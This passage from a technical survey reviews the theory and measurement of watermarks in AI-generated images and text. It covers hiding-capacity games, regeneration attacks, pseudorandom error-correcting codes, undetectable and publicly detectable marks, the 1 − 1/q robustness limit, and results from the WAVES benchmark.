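
where I_pen = ½ log₂(1 + D_irr/σ²) is a penalty for using the wrong model. With σ² = 1 and D_irr = 0.1, the error at 1 bit per sample is at least 0.375, compared with 0.25 for a forger who has the provider's own model. However much information the forger gathers, it never falls below 0.1.

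The theorem assumes Gaussian noise with the same covariance for both models, and Lee and colleagues present the comparison with compression as an abstraction. The bound also adds a KL divergence directly to a squared error. This is plausible because the KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means. But the size of the floor depends on that assumption and on the units, so the floor's existence is more credible than any particular value for it.

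Forgery is possible even with a positive floor, because detectors must tolerate some error in the recovered noise to withstand ordinary compression, and a forged copy can fall within that tolerance. Since forgeries had passed in earlier work, Lee and colleagues propose a separate test to run before the watermark check. It looks for the characteristic ways a mismatched model distorts the noise, such as a consistent shift in its direction. In their experiments, the test separated forgeries from genuine pictures while still tolerating common distortions.

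## How much of a mark survives regeneration

Regeneration gives an attacker more freedom than compression does because it can redraw every detail of a picture. The idea that a mark has a capacity comes from information theorists, who were studying active attackers two decades before generative models made regeneration easy.

### A game with two budgets

Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, described watermarking as a game between a hider and an attacker. The hider embeds a message in a host signal, such as a photograph, with a distortion of at most D₁. The attacker then tries to destroy the message by changing the marked signal, with a further distortion of at most D₂. The hider moves first, and the attacker knows the method but not the secret key. The value of the game is the hiding capacity, the largest number of bits per sample that the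 hider can get past the best possible attack. Moulin and O'Sullivan found that many systems of the time operated far below this capacity.

Liu and Li (2026), in *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, restate the formula as

C = max min [ I(U; Y | K) − I(U; S | K) ]

Here S is the host signal, Y is the signal after the attack, K is the information the encoder and decoder share, and U is the codeword the encoder picks to represent the message. The first term is how much information the attacked signal carries about the codeword. The second is how much of the codeword's information the encoder uses to fit it to the host. The maximum is over everything the hider can do within D₁, and the minimum is over all attacks within D₂.

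The 2003 result assumed that the attack treats each sample separately and that the decoder has a full description of the attack. The second assumption is reasonable for a very long signal, because the hider can use a small part of it for known symbols that show what the attack did. Liu and Li drop both assumptions. Their code has to work against every attack in a given class, and their bound on its error rate grows with the number of substantially different attacks in that class.

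*The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, which Aaron Cohen and Amos Lapidoth presented in part in 2000, assumes a Gaussian host signal and limits the squared error that the hider and the attacker can each introduce. Suppose the host has a variance of 10, the hider's limit D₁ is 1 and the attacker's limit D₂ is 5. An attacker who adds independent noise leaves a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂), or 0.13 bits per sample. The best attack within the same limit shrinks the marked signal to about 59% of its size and then adds a smaller amount of noise, leaving only 0.08 bits. Cohen and Lapidoth point out that this attack is essentially optimal lossy compression, so an ideal codec is also the most damaging attack in this game.

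They also proved that the capacity drops to zero if the two sides only have to respect their limits on average. In the example, an attacker with an average limit of 5 could replace about 40% of the marked signals with silence and leave the rest unchanged, and no code can recover a message from silence. Claims of robustness up to a certain distortion therefore need a limit that holds for each picture or recording.

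Gaussian signals are the easiest to mark among signals of equal power. If the original signal takes only two values, an attacker can round every marked sample to the nearer one, which undoes small changes. When the marker and the attacker may each distort the signal by up to 1% of its power, the Gaussian formula gives about half a bit per sample, but rounding leaves at most 0.08 bits.

The game doesn't fit regeneration well because its budgets measure how far each sample moves. Redrawing the gravel behind the red bicycle exceeds any small squared-error budget, even though the picture is as good as before. Later work instead describes the attack as a process and calculates how much of the mark can survive it.

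### Noise followed by restoration

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that regeneration removes marks that change an image only slightly. The theorem treats regeneration as two steps. The attacker first converts the image to a representation, such as the pixels themselves or a compressed latent, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every number in it. A generative model then restores a clean image from the noisy representation.

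Let d be the greatest distance that the mark can move the representation, which means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Every detector with a false positive rate of a then misses at least this share of marked images:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − d/s )

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the paper, d is the distance between the marked and unmarked pixels, multiplied by the factor by which the representation stretches or shrinks that distance. Some lines of the published proof divide by s² instead of s, but the theorem has the correct scaling.

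The proof compares two clouds of possible noisy representations, one centred on the unmarked image and one on the marked image. The clouds have the same shape, and their centres are at most d apart. Only the position along the line between the centres helps to tell the clouds apart, so the problem reduces to distinguishing two bell curves whose averages differ by at most d/s standard deviations. The best possible test sets a threshold on that line. Restoration uses only the noisy representation, so it can't bring back information about which cloud the point came from. The limit therefore holds for every restoring model, every watermark that moves the representation by at most d, and every detector, even one that has the unmarked original to compare with.

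| d/s | Most that any detector can catch at 1% false positives | Most at 3 false positives in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 75% | 16% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 84% |

The ratio d/s, like the z-score of a text watermark, is the average score, in standard deviations, that an ideal detector would give a marked image after the noise is added. At a ratio of 1, a detector with 1% false positives does little better than flagging images at random. At a ratio of 5, the theorem gives an attacker almost no guarantee of evading detection.

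A small ratio d/s is harder to reach in a larger picture, because the distance d adds up over the whole image while s is the noise on each number. Doubling the width and height doubles d if the mark is equally faint. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 brightness values, and three of the four pixel marks that Zhao and colleagues examined change each value by roughly 1% of the full range, which makes d about 8.9 times the full range. To bring d/s down to 1 by adding noise directly to the pixels, the attacker would need noise almost nine times the full range, and no model could recover the picture from that.

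The theorem is more useful to an attacker because the attacker can choose the representation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of one that keeps only the directions in which natural images vary. If it keeps 1% of the dimensions and the mark is a random pattern, d falls to about a tenth. Most of the picture's own variation remains, so the picture can withstand much more noise. Nobody has a useful general limit on the stretching factor for neural representations, although one can measure it for any particular pair of marked and unmarked images. A designer could choose a mark to which one representation is unusually sensitive, but that wouldn't help against an attacker who used a different one.

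The theorem also requires the noise to be random and independent of the image. If a deterministic filter gives even slightly different outputs for the marked and unmarked versions, they remain distinguishable in principle. Autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, often add noise whose size depends on the image. Zhao and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the amount of noise could reveal the mark.

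In practice, regeneration can remove a mark with less noise than the theorem requires. An ordinary detector must work on millions of pictures without the unmarked originals, so it can fail at noise levels where an ideal detector would still succeed. For the marks that Zhao and colleagues checked, measured detection after regeneration was below the theoretical limit.

### The quality of the restored image

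A second theorem covers quality. Suppose a model is given a noisy version of the unmarked image and restores it to within some distance of the original, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. If the same model is given a noisy version of the marked image instead, the theorem limits how much its chance of failure can rise, depending on d/s. That chance is at most 0.33% when d/s is 1 and at most 24% when d/s is 3.

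The attacker's result is therefore almost as close to the unmarked original as it would be if the image had never been marked. But this theorem only preserves whatever quality the model already achieves. Adding more noise strengthens the first guarantee but makes restoration harder. Unlimited noise destroys both the mark and the picture, while no noise leaves the marked copy unchanged. The theorems don't establish whether some level in between removes the mark and keeps the picture, because that depends on how well the model restores that kind of image.

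The second theorem measures fidelity, so an attacker who cares only about realism has more room than it allows for.

### Marks that change the layout or meaning

The bound on detection is useful only when d is small compared with the noise. A mark that determines where a tree stands or how a figure is posed produces a different picture from the one the generator would have made without it. Two unrelated pictures whose brightness values have a standard deviation of 25% of the full range differ by about 35% at a typical pixel, so d is about 35 times as large as for a mark that changes each value by 1%. With noise that would limit a detector of the fainter mark to 9.2%, d is 35 times the noise here, and the theorem allows practically perfect detection.

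Zhao and colleagues accept this and suggest marks that preserve a picture's meaning rather than its pixels. One example, ring patterns in the starting noise of a diffusion model, survived the paper's regeneration tests. The paper counts these marks as "visible" because the marked and unmarked pictures differ noticeably, but someone who sees only the marked picture would not notice the mark.

A mark outside this bound is not necessarily robust. The random walk of Zhang and colleagues can change layout and meaning as well as texture, and it does not depend on the size of d.

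Hiding information in meaning also has a drawback, because there are fewer meanings than wordings and so fewer choices to carry a message. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, extended Moulin and O'Sullivan's game by sorting symbols into groups of synonyms. The hider chooses a meaning, a fixed random process picks the wording, and separate limits apply to changes in wording and meaning. With four equally likely words in two pairs of synonyms, for example, a free choice of word can carry two bits and a choice of meaning only one. Huo and Xiang proved that when neither side may change the meaning beyond what the classical game would allow, hiding in meaning has at most the classical capacity. It can exceed that capacity only if the looser limits on meaning help the hider more than the attacker.

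### When the attacker reuses the generator

The survival of a mark in the latent depends on how much of the latent the regenerated picture still reflects. Jeon, Lee and Lim (2026), in *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators*, calculated this exactly for a simple generator. Each output sample is the sum of a part determined by the prompt, a latent value and noise added by the generator, all of which are Gaussian. In their numerical example the latent has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, so outputs for the same prompt have a variance of 5.

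The provider can choose only the latent and can't alter the generator. The mark must also be distortion-free for every prompt and every message, so all of its capacity comes from the key, which in the example supplies two secret bits per sample.

The attacker, who has the marked output and the prompt, chooses a new latent and reruns the same generator. Jeon and colleagues impose two constraints from rate-distortion-perception theory. The new output must follow the generator's ordinary distribution for that prompt, and its average squared error from the marked output must be at most D.

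The attacker must keep the output natural and within a limited distance of the original, which forces them to keep part of the mark. Both outputs have a variance of 5, so the squared error between them is 10 minus twice their covariance. If the error is at most D, the correlation between the original and new outputs, β, must be at least 1 − D/10.

The attack also has to change the output by some minimum amount, because the generator adds new noise every time it runs. The closest possible copy comes from scaling the old output down to the variance of the latent and using the result as the new latent. Its correlation with the old output is √(4/5), or about 0.89, and its squared error is about 1.06. If the generator added no noise, the closest copy would be identical to the marked output and the mark would survive intact.

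If σ² is the variance of the output, σ_U² the variance of the latent, k the number of key bits per sample and n the number of rounds, the capacity that remains is

C = ½ log₂ [ σ² / (σ² − β^(2n) σ_U² (1 − 2^(−2k))) ]

With the example's numbers and the gentlest regeneration, this simplifies to ½ log₂ [ 1 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.8ⁿ) ]. The table also gives the squared error relative to the original marked output and the minimum number of samples for an eight-bit message, assuming an ideal code.

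| Rounds | Capacity (bits per sample) | Squared error from the marked output | Samples for 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.3 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 6.7 | about 130 |

One round of regeneration leaves two thirds of the capacity. Even after ten rounds, a provider can compensate by spreading the message over more samples. For example, an eight-bit identifier with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 needs 23 bits, and a picture with 10,000 samples keeps more capacity than that for 24 rounds. By then the squared error is about 9.3, close to the squared error of 10 between two unrelated outputs for the same prompt. In this model, an attacker can remove the mark completely only by destroying almost all resemblance to the marked picture.

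An attacker who doesn't need the output to resemble the original picture can ask the generator for a new one. The squared error is then 10 and the capacity is zero after one round. A distortion limit therefore protects a mark only if the attacker wants that original picture.

### One round against every attack, many rounds against one kind

Jeon and colleagues proved that, within their model of a single round of regeneration, one code and one detector can achieve the stated capacity against every attack that treats each sample separately, keeps the outputs realistic and stays within a distortion limit. The detector doesn't need to see the prompt or know which attack took place, and the provider only has to know the distortion limit in advance. The proof relies on the fact that, among all pairs of Gaussian variables with a given correlation, jointly Gaussian pairs share the least information.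 The realism and distortion constraints fix the distribution and the minimum correlation, so a Gaussian attack is the worst case.

For repeated rounds, the formula covers only attacks in which every round scales the previous output and adds Gaussian noise. Jeon and colleagues don't claim that this is the most damaging sequence, and they leave the general problem open. At the gentlest setting, only one attack is possible per round, so the figures in the table are exact there. If each round may cause more distortion, an attacker might combine different kinds of change to make the correlation fall faster than the formula predicts.

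Within the Gaussian family, splitting the attack into rounds gives no advantage. The capacity depends only on the final correlation with the marked output, so five weak rounds with a total squared error of 4.3 remove as much of the mark as one stronger round with the same error.

### Which parts of the latent are worth marking

Some changes to a generator's latent have a large effect on the output, while others have an effect barely larger than the generator's own noise. Jeon and colleagues extended their unattacked model to several independent directions and found that a provider with a short key should use it on the strongest directions first. A direction that has no effect on the output can't carry any part of the mark, however long the key.

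Regeneration makes this difference larger. The figures below come from applying the one-dimensional formula to each direction separately, with an unlimited key. If the latent's effect in some direction has seven times the variance of the generator's noise, that direction can carry 1.5 bits per sample before regeneration and 1.05 after one gentle round, so it keeps about 70% of its capacity. If the effect has only a fifth of the noise's variance, the capacity falls from 0.13 to 0.02 bits, or about 15% of the original. Compression had a similar effect on marks in broad shapes and fine texture.

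### How far the Gaussian model carries over

Real generators are not Gaussian. An image model turns its latent into a picture through many nonlinear steps, and one number in the latent can affect thousands of pixels. A detector has to estimate the latent from the finished picture, which introduces errors that the Gaussian model leaves out. The theorem also assumes an attack that treats each sample separately, whereas neighbouring parts of a picture depend on one another. Shifting or rotating the picture, or moving an object within it, breaks that assumption.

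The capacity is also a theoretical maximum for very long signals and ideal codes. Existing latent marks may reach only a small part of it, as Moulin and O'Sullivan found for the systems of their time. At two secret bits per sample, a picture with 10,000 samples needs 20,000 bits. A provider who reuses those bits for many pictures loses the exact guarantee that the outputs look ordinary, for the same reason that repeated requests can expose a distortion-free text mark.

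The calculation gives a generator and a distortion-free mark that a single regeneration does not erase, so the general claim that one regeneration must erase any mark is false. For an actual image model, how much of the mark survives has to be measured, and it will depend on how much each attack changes the marked picture.

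## Marks with proven robustness and the limit on their error tolerance

Jeon and colleagues could calculate how much of a mark survives regeneration because they chose a simple generator. Cryptographers instead prove robustness for any generator by restricting how an editor may change the output. Each guarantee covers a specified class of changes and includes a bound on the false positive rate. Some of the proofs are unconditional, and others assume that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any realistic computer. The guarantees usually also require the output to contain a minimum amount of entropy.

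The proofs use a security parameter λ, roughly the length of the key in bits. They show that the rates of false positives and misses are "negligible", meaning that both shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as λ grows. This guarantee applies to sufficiently long keys and texts, and a 500-word essay may be too short.

### Undetectable watermarks

Repeated requests can expose a distortion-free mark. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, proposed a stronger standard, under which a mark is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, even if it can send any number of prompts and adapt them to the answers. Any efficient quality test would itself be such a program, so an undetectable mark can't noticeably lower the score on any of these tests, including those not yet invented.

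Their generator starts by sampling text normally and tracks its empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would write exactly that text. Once a stretch of text has enough entropy, the generator feeds it into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose results look random to anyone without the key, and uses the results to steer its next choices. Because the stretch is very unlikely to recur, these choices look freshly random each time. The green-list scheme also derives its randomness from preceding words, but its window has a fixed length, while this one grows when the text is predictable. The only assumption is that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

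The mark is undetectable and almost never causes a false positive, whatever the model or text. The theorem guarantees detection only if the empirical entropy is at least on the order of λ√L, where L is the length of the text in binary digits. Suppose each word takes 17 digits and each digit has 0.1 bits of entropy. Ignoring the constant the theorem leaves out, λ = 100 requires a million digits, or about 59,000 words. With λ = 10, the text needs only about 590 words, but the guarantees are much weaker. Christ and colleagues leave open whether the requirement has to grow with L.

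Some minimum is unavoidable because if a model gives an answer with a probability of 1 in 128, a user who repeats the prompt a few thousand times will see that answer dozens of times and notice if a mark has made it rarer or more common.

The mark survives cropping because the detector can find it in any long enough unbroken piece of the text. It doesn't survive edits scattered through the whole text, because they change the stretches that the detector needs to recompute the choices. Christ and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable mark can be completely unremovable.

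### Codes that look random

A mark needs redundancy, like that of an error-correcting code, to survive scattered edits. But redundancy creates a pattern, and an undetectable mark must look patternless to people without the key. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed codes that meet both requirements. An attacker without the key can't tell the codewords from random digits, even after collecting as many as is realistically possible, but someone with the key can recognise a codeword even after many of its digits have changed.

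The generator uses a codeword in place of its random numbers. Suppose the model writes binary digits and gives 1 a probability p of at most one half. If the codeword's next digit is 0, the generator writes 0. If it is 1, the generator writes 1 with probability 2p. Since codeword digits are 0 or 1 equally often, the generator writes 1 with overall probability p, which matches the model's probability. If 1 is the likelier digit, the same rule applies with the digits swapped. The text therefore follows the codeword more closely where the model's probabilities for 0 and 1 are closer to equal.

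| Probability of the likelier digit | Text matches the codeword |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 51% |

The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword. Neither the model nor the prompt is needed. The key is a list of parity checks, each of which is a set of t positions whose digits should add up to an even number. The encoder picks a random string that passes all the checks and then deliberately flips some of its digits. An unrelated text passes about half of the checks. If a share e of the digits is wrong, counting the deliberate flips, the model's own preferences and any editing, a marked text passes a share of

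1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2

The surplus shrinks quickly as errors or t increase. The table gives the approximate number of checks needed for an average score four standard deviations above chance. The codeword needs at least that many digits, because the checks must be independent.

| Wrong digits | Checks needed, t = 3 | Checks needed, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 130 |
| 10% | 61 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 340 | 440,000 |
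| 30% | 3,900 | 1.5 billion |
| 40% | 250,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

A small t makes the mark more robust but easier to find. With 10,000 digits, there are about 170 billion sets of three positions (t = 3), few enough for an attacker to test them all against a collection of marked outputs, and about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten (t = 10). Christ and Gunn let t grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which keeps the code secret and still lets it tolerate any fixed error rate below one half. The table shows how long the codewords may have to be. Even before any editing, a text whose digits are 90% predictable has 40% errors.

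The secrecy of the codewords depends on Learning Parity with Noise, the assumption that noisy sums of known binary vectors are indistinguishable from random digits. Christ and Gunn need either an especially strong version of it or the ordinary version together with a less established assumption called planted XOR. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that, by a published theorem, the planted XOR assumption was false for their original parameters, so Christ and Gunn changed them. They also fixed their robustness proof, which had not accounted for the fact that edits to one part of a long text could depend on codewords in earlier parts.

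The resulting watermark withstands random substitutions at any rate below one half if the text has enough entropy. Deletions are harder to withstand because they shift everything after them. Christ and Gunn replace each codeword digit with a long block of random digits in which that digit is the majority. A block of 10,000 random digits typically has about 80 more of one digit than of the other, so small shifts at its edges rarely change the majority. This version also withstands random deletions, but it makes the codeword much longer and works only if the text repeats few words.

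### Edits that an editor chooses

Golowich and Moitra (2024) proved in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* that an undetectable mark can withstand a fixed fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses them. This matters because people don't delete words at random when they edit text.

The encoder starts with a binary codeword, about half of whose digits are 1s, and lists the positions of the 1s in random order with some repeats. The decoder puts a 1 at every position on the list. Because the order of the list doesn't matter, a deletion doesn't disturb what follows, as it would if the digits were written in order. Inserting or deleting an entry changes at most one digit, and replacing an entry changes at most two. A secret table gives each position several alternative symbols, so that an editor can't tell which entries stand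 for the same position. The generator steers its choice of tokens towards these symbols without changing the model's probabilities.

The proof assumes that certain keyed functions look random on random inputs even though each reads only a few bits of its input. Golowich and Moitra consider this assumption weaker than those of Christ and Gunn. However, their theorem applies only when the vocabulary is large and the text's entropy is at least a constant fraction of the maximum.

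The theorem's constants are restrictive. The text's entropy must be more than 6α times the maximum possible, where α is a parameter, so α has to be below 1/6. The tolerated share of edits is below α²/24, which is less than about one token in 860. With a code of 1,000 symbols, the vocabulary needs at least 10⁵⁶ entries. Golowich and Moitra suggest grouping consecutive tokens into larger units, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each unit would have to contain about 12. Replacing a scattered 5% of tokens, their own example of an easy attack, would damage about 46% of these units. The constants come from a general proof, and a practical version might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

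They see the likely editors as either "honest", such as a journalist improving an AI draft, or "lazy", such as a student with an hour left before a deadline.

### Marks that anyone can check

Each of these detectors needs a secret key, so the public has to trust whoever holds it. Christ and colleagues note that a provider could publish the key. Anyone could then detect the mark, and the quality of the text would be unaffected for any purpose that doesn't involve the key. But publishing the key would also let anyone forge the mark.

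*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses a digital signature instead. The generator writes an opening passage, signs a hash of it with a private key and hides the signature in the text that follows. To hide each bit, it redrafts a short block until the block's hash gives the right bit, which takes two drafts on average. Anyone with the public key can recover and check the signature, but only the provider can produce a new one.

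Each block needs enough entropy to allow alternative drafts, although error correction can make up for some blocks with too little. The text also has to be long enough to hold the whole signature. If a signature has 300 bits and each bit takes ten words, the signed passage has more than 3,000 words. The mark survives if one such passage remains intact.

Christ and Gunn combine a public detector with a secret, robust one. The public detector identifies which parts of a text the model wrote, and nobody can forge a text that passes it. An unforgeable detector can't also tolerate edits freely. If someone inserts "not" into a model's sentence, a robust detector should still flag the text, but a public detector that did so would attribute to the model a statement it never made. Using two detectors avoids this conflict.

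### The limit at 1 − 1/q

The May 2026 revision of *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* proves that no scheme can combine a negligible false positive rate with reliable detection once an attacker may independently change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols, where q is the size of the alphabet. The limit is 50% for binary codes and 75% for codes with four symbols.

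In the proof, an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. A random symbol equals the old one with probability 1/q, so on average a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols changes. The result is a completely random string that doesn't depend on the key. A detector with few false positives must reject random strings, but a robust detector must accept this one, so no detector can do both. If the detector wrongly flags a share c of random strings, it misses about 1 − c of the attacked ones. The proof needs no computational assumption, and it still holds if the detector also sees the prompt.

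Simple codes come arbitrarily close to the limit of one half. Suppose the key is a string of 10,000 random bits and the codeword is the key itself. An unrelated string agrees with the key in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50. After someone changes 45% of the bits, the codeword still agrees in 5,500 places, ten standard deviations above chance. This code always sends the same codeword, so it can't be undetectable. Christ and Gunn's codes are undetectable and reach the same limit for independent errors, if the codewords are long enough.

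Despite the limit, a mark can survive some changes to more than half the bits. If every bit is flipped, for example, a detector could flip them back. The limit also doesn't account for quality. For a language model with 100,000 tokens, the limit is 99.999%, and a text with that many random words would be gibberish, so the limit isn't very informative about realistic editing of text. It matters more when a generator can lose half of its encoded bits and the content still looks the same.

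### An invisible edit that reaches the limit

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2025) builds an image watermark from a pseudorandom code. In the version tested, an image starts from 16,384 random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The generator keeps the size of each number and sets its sign according to the codeword. Since the codeword looks random, so does the starting noise, and the mark doesn't reduce image quality by any measure that a computer can efficiently calculate. To check an image, the detector runs the generation process backwards and estimates the signs. Even when the image hasn't been edited, only about 90% of these estimates are correct.

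*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* reports that this mark remained detectable after ordinary edits, even when they visibly damaged the picture. Noise, blur and changes of colour or contrast never produced more than 26% wrong signs, and the error-correcting decoder then reduced the errors to below 1%. Heavy compression produced 32% to 34% wrong signs.

Resampling the whole picture on a slightly different grid, a routine edit, made about 50% of the signs wrong. The edited pictures looked almost identical to the originals, but the decoder never recovered the codeword in more than a thousand tests. The paper notes that this edit is not the random replacement in the theorem, although it produces about the same error rate.

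The number of wrong symbols is therefore a poor measure of how much change people see. Heavy compression caused visible damage and corrupted a third of the signs, while an almost invisible edit corrupted half. Similarly, in text, a paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the meaning, while a single inserted "not" reverses it.

The edit may not have erased all the information, either. In one of the paper's examples, 48.07% of the signs were wrong. If the signs are independent, chance would give 50% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the picture still matched its starting noise almost five standard deviations better than chance. A provider that had stored the original signs could have detected this match, but a detector with only the parity checks could not, because with t = 3 the share of checks that pass would exceed chance by only about 3 in 100,000. A detector might also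 do better by working out how the picture had shifted and reversing the shift. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to random replacements and this edit is the same every time.

### How latent marks respond to changes

*On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines marks in the starting noise more generally. Some of these marks use patterns, such as rings, that look the same after rotation. The paper proves that this symmetry doesn't carry over to the finished picture. If someone rotates, scales or shifts the picture, running the generator backwards doesn't give back the same noise, even in a mathematical representation designed to cancel out such changes.

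Exact invariance is more than a detector needs, since it only has to find something close enough to the mark. Yeh and colleagues therefore derived a formula for how much change a mark can tolerate. The detector accepts a picture if the recovered pattern lies within a distance R of the true one, and a lower false positive rate requires a smaller R. Even without editing, numerical errors can shift the pattern by up to r. The Lipschitz constant of an operation is the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. If K is the product of the constants for generating a picture and for recovering the pattern from it, the mark survives any sufficiently small edit whose own constant is at most

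R / (K r) − 1

Suppose R is ten times r. If K is 2, the formula covers edits with a constant of up to 4. If K is 5, it covers only those up to 1, the constant for leaving the picture unchanged. If K is 10, it covers nothing useful. Yeh and colleagues proved that both generation and its reversal amplify differences, so K is likely to be large.

The formula gives a sufficient condition, so a mark can survive edits that it doesn't cover. At K = 6, it wouldn't guarantee detection of even an unedited picture, which detectors routinely identify. The experiments are better evidence of weakness. They used thresholds set for 1% false positives, and stronger edits moved the recovered pattern steadily further from the true one. A QR-like pattern was vulnerable to rotation, but a ring pattern was still detected after a rotation of five degrees, although its distance from the true pattern grew. With a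 stricter false positive rate, the detector would have missed more of the edited pictures.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that continuing to develop latent marks is counterproductive and recommend adding marks to finished pictures instead. Such marks avoid the amplification, but Zhao and colleagues proved that regeneration can remove marks that change an image only slightly. Yeh and colleagues also argue that latent marks become robust by moving the starting noise away from its normal distribution, which reduces image quality. The mark by Gunn, Zhao and Song is a counterexample, at least for robustness to compression and noise, because it leaves the distribution looking unchanged and spreads its evidence over the signs of thousands of noise values.

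### Could a proof cover what people see?

These theorems define changes by the number of replaced symbols, the number of edits to a string or the distance between arrays of numbers. None covers a class of changes defined by what people notice. When the assumptions of the random-walk theorem hold, no mark can survive every change that preserves response quality, so any class of changes that a mark provably survives would have to be narrower, such as changes that leave a particular picture looking the same.

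A robustness guarantee against invisible changes can cover only a single change, or a fixed number of them, measured from the marked original. Changing one pixel by one brightness level is invisible, but enough such changes turn any picture into any other. A mark that survived an unlimited series of them would therefore have to be present in every picture.

For text, the formula in *PASA* comes closest to proven robustness. It gives the lowest possible miss rate for a mark that must survive any rewording within a class of meaning, but it assumes the classes are already defined. In practice a trained model decides which texts mean the same, and researchers can measure how often it agrees with human readers but can't prove that it always will. The guarantee doesn't cover a paraphrase that the model puts in a different class.

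Geometric edits are easier to handle because a detector can check them one by one. Suppose it tries 10,000 combinations of position, size and angle and flags a picture if any of them reveals the mark. To keep the overall false positive rate at 3 in 100,000, each attempt needs a rate of 3 in a billion, which requires about 13 more bits of entropy. A mark spread over 16,384 signs can supply them. But realignment doesn't restore the original pixels exactly, and no theorem bounds how many signs a real image model would then get wrong.

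## Image watermark benchmarks and competitions

No theorem covers the changes to an image that people wouldn't notice, so researchers have to measure how well watermarks survive them. Until 2024 their results were hard to compare, because some reported the share of message bits decoded correctly and others the detection rate at 1% false positives or the AUROC. In *WAVES*, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that none of six earlier studies had tested detection and image quality together over a range of attack strengths, and they built a benchmark that does. The watermarks and image generators it covers are now old, but later researchers still use its classification of attacks.

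### Detection and quality on one chart

The benchmark's main chart plots detection rate on the vertical axis against quality loss on the horizontal axis. The detection rate is the share of marked pictures that the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked ones. An and colleagues applied most kinds of change at several strengths, and each strength gives one point. As a change gets stronger, the points usually move down and to the right, because more marks disappear and the pictures get worse. An attacker wants a point in the lower left corner, where the mark is gone and the picture looks as good as before.

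Holding the false positive rate fixed matters because a summary score such as AUROC can look good even when a detector is of little practical use. If the scores of marked and unmarked pictures follow two bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92, but the detector catches only 14% of marked pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Such a low rate is also hard to measure. With 5,000 unmarked pictures, the threshold depends on about five of them, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.23%.

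The horizontal axis combines eight automatic scores. Three compare a picture's pixels with those of the original, and a fourth compares features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. Two others measure realism by comparing a set of pictures with a reference set. The last two are models' predictions of how attractive a picture is and how many flaws it has.

The quality scores use different units, so An and colleagues put them on a common scale. For each score, they pooled all the altered images in the benchmark and set the 10th percentile of quality loss to 0.1 and the 90th percentile to 0.9. They ranked the alterations by the quality loss at which detection falls to 95%, breaking ties by the loss at which it falls to 70%, then by average detection and average loss.

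### Where three marks failed

An and colleagues tested 26 kinds of change to watermarked images. Twelve are distortions such as rotation, blur and JPEG compression, six are forms of regeneration, and eight are adversarial attacks, which compute small changes designed to mislead a neural network.

The three watermarks tested work at different stages. Tree-Ring adds a ring pattern to the generator's starting noise. Stable Signature retrains the generator's decoder, the part that turns the latent into pixels, so that every image it produces carries a message. StegaStamp adds a message to the finished image, and its designers trained it on simulated distortions so that it would survive use in the physical world. The table shows detection rates averaged over all the strengths tested and quality loss averaged over the three watermarks.

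| Change | Quality loss | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.64 | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Cropping and resizing | 0.46 | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| Blur | 1.21 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| JPEG compression | 0.28 | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| One regeneration by a diffusion model | 0.32 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
| Four such regenerations | 0.46 | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% |
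| Adversarial, attacker has the generator's autoencoder | 0.24 | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Regeneration removed Stable Signature almost completely, because the provider's own decoder embeds the message and regeneration uses a different decoder. Zhao and colleagues' theorem about noise and restoration also predicts this removal for any mark that changes a picture only slightly.

Tree-Ring survived regeneration in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but An and colleagues found that a single regeneration removed it from many pictures at their stricter threshold. It was most vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Its detector estimates the starting noise from the latent, so a small change to the picture that disturbs the latent also disturbs that estimate. Attackers using the same autoencoder as the generator cut average detection to 44.8%, but with other autoencoders it stayed between 89% and 93%. An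 and colleagues therefore advise providers not to build marked generators on publicly available autoencoders.

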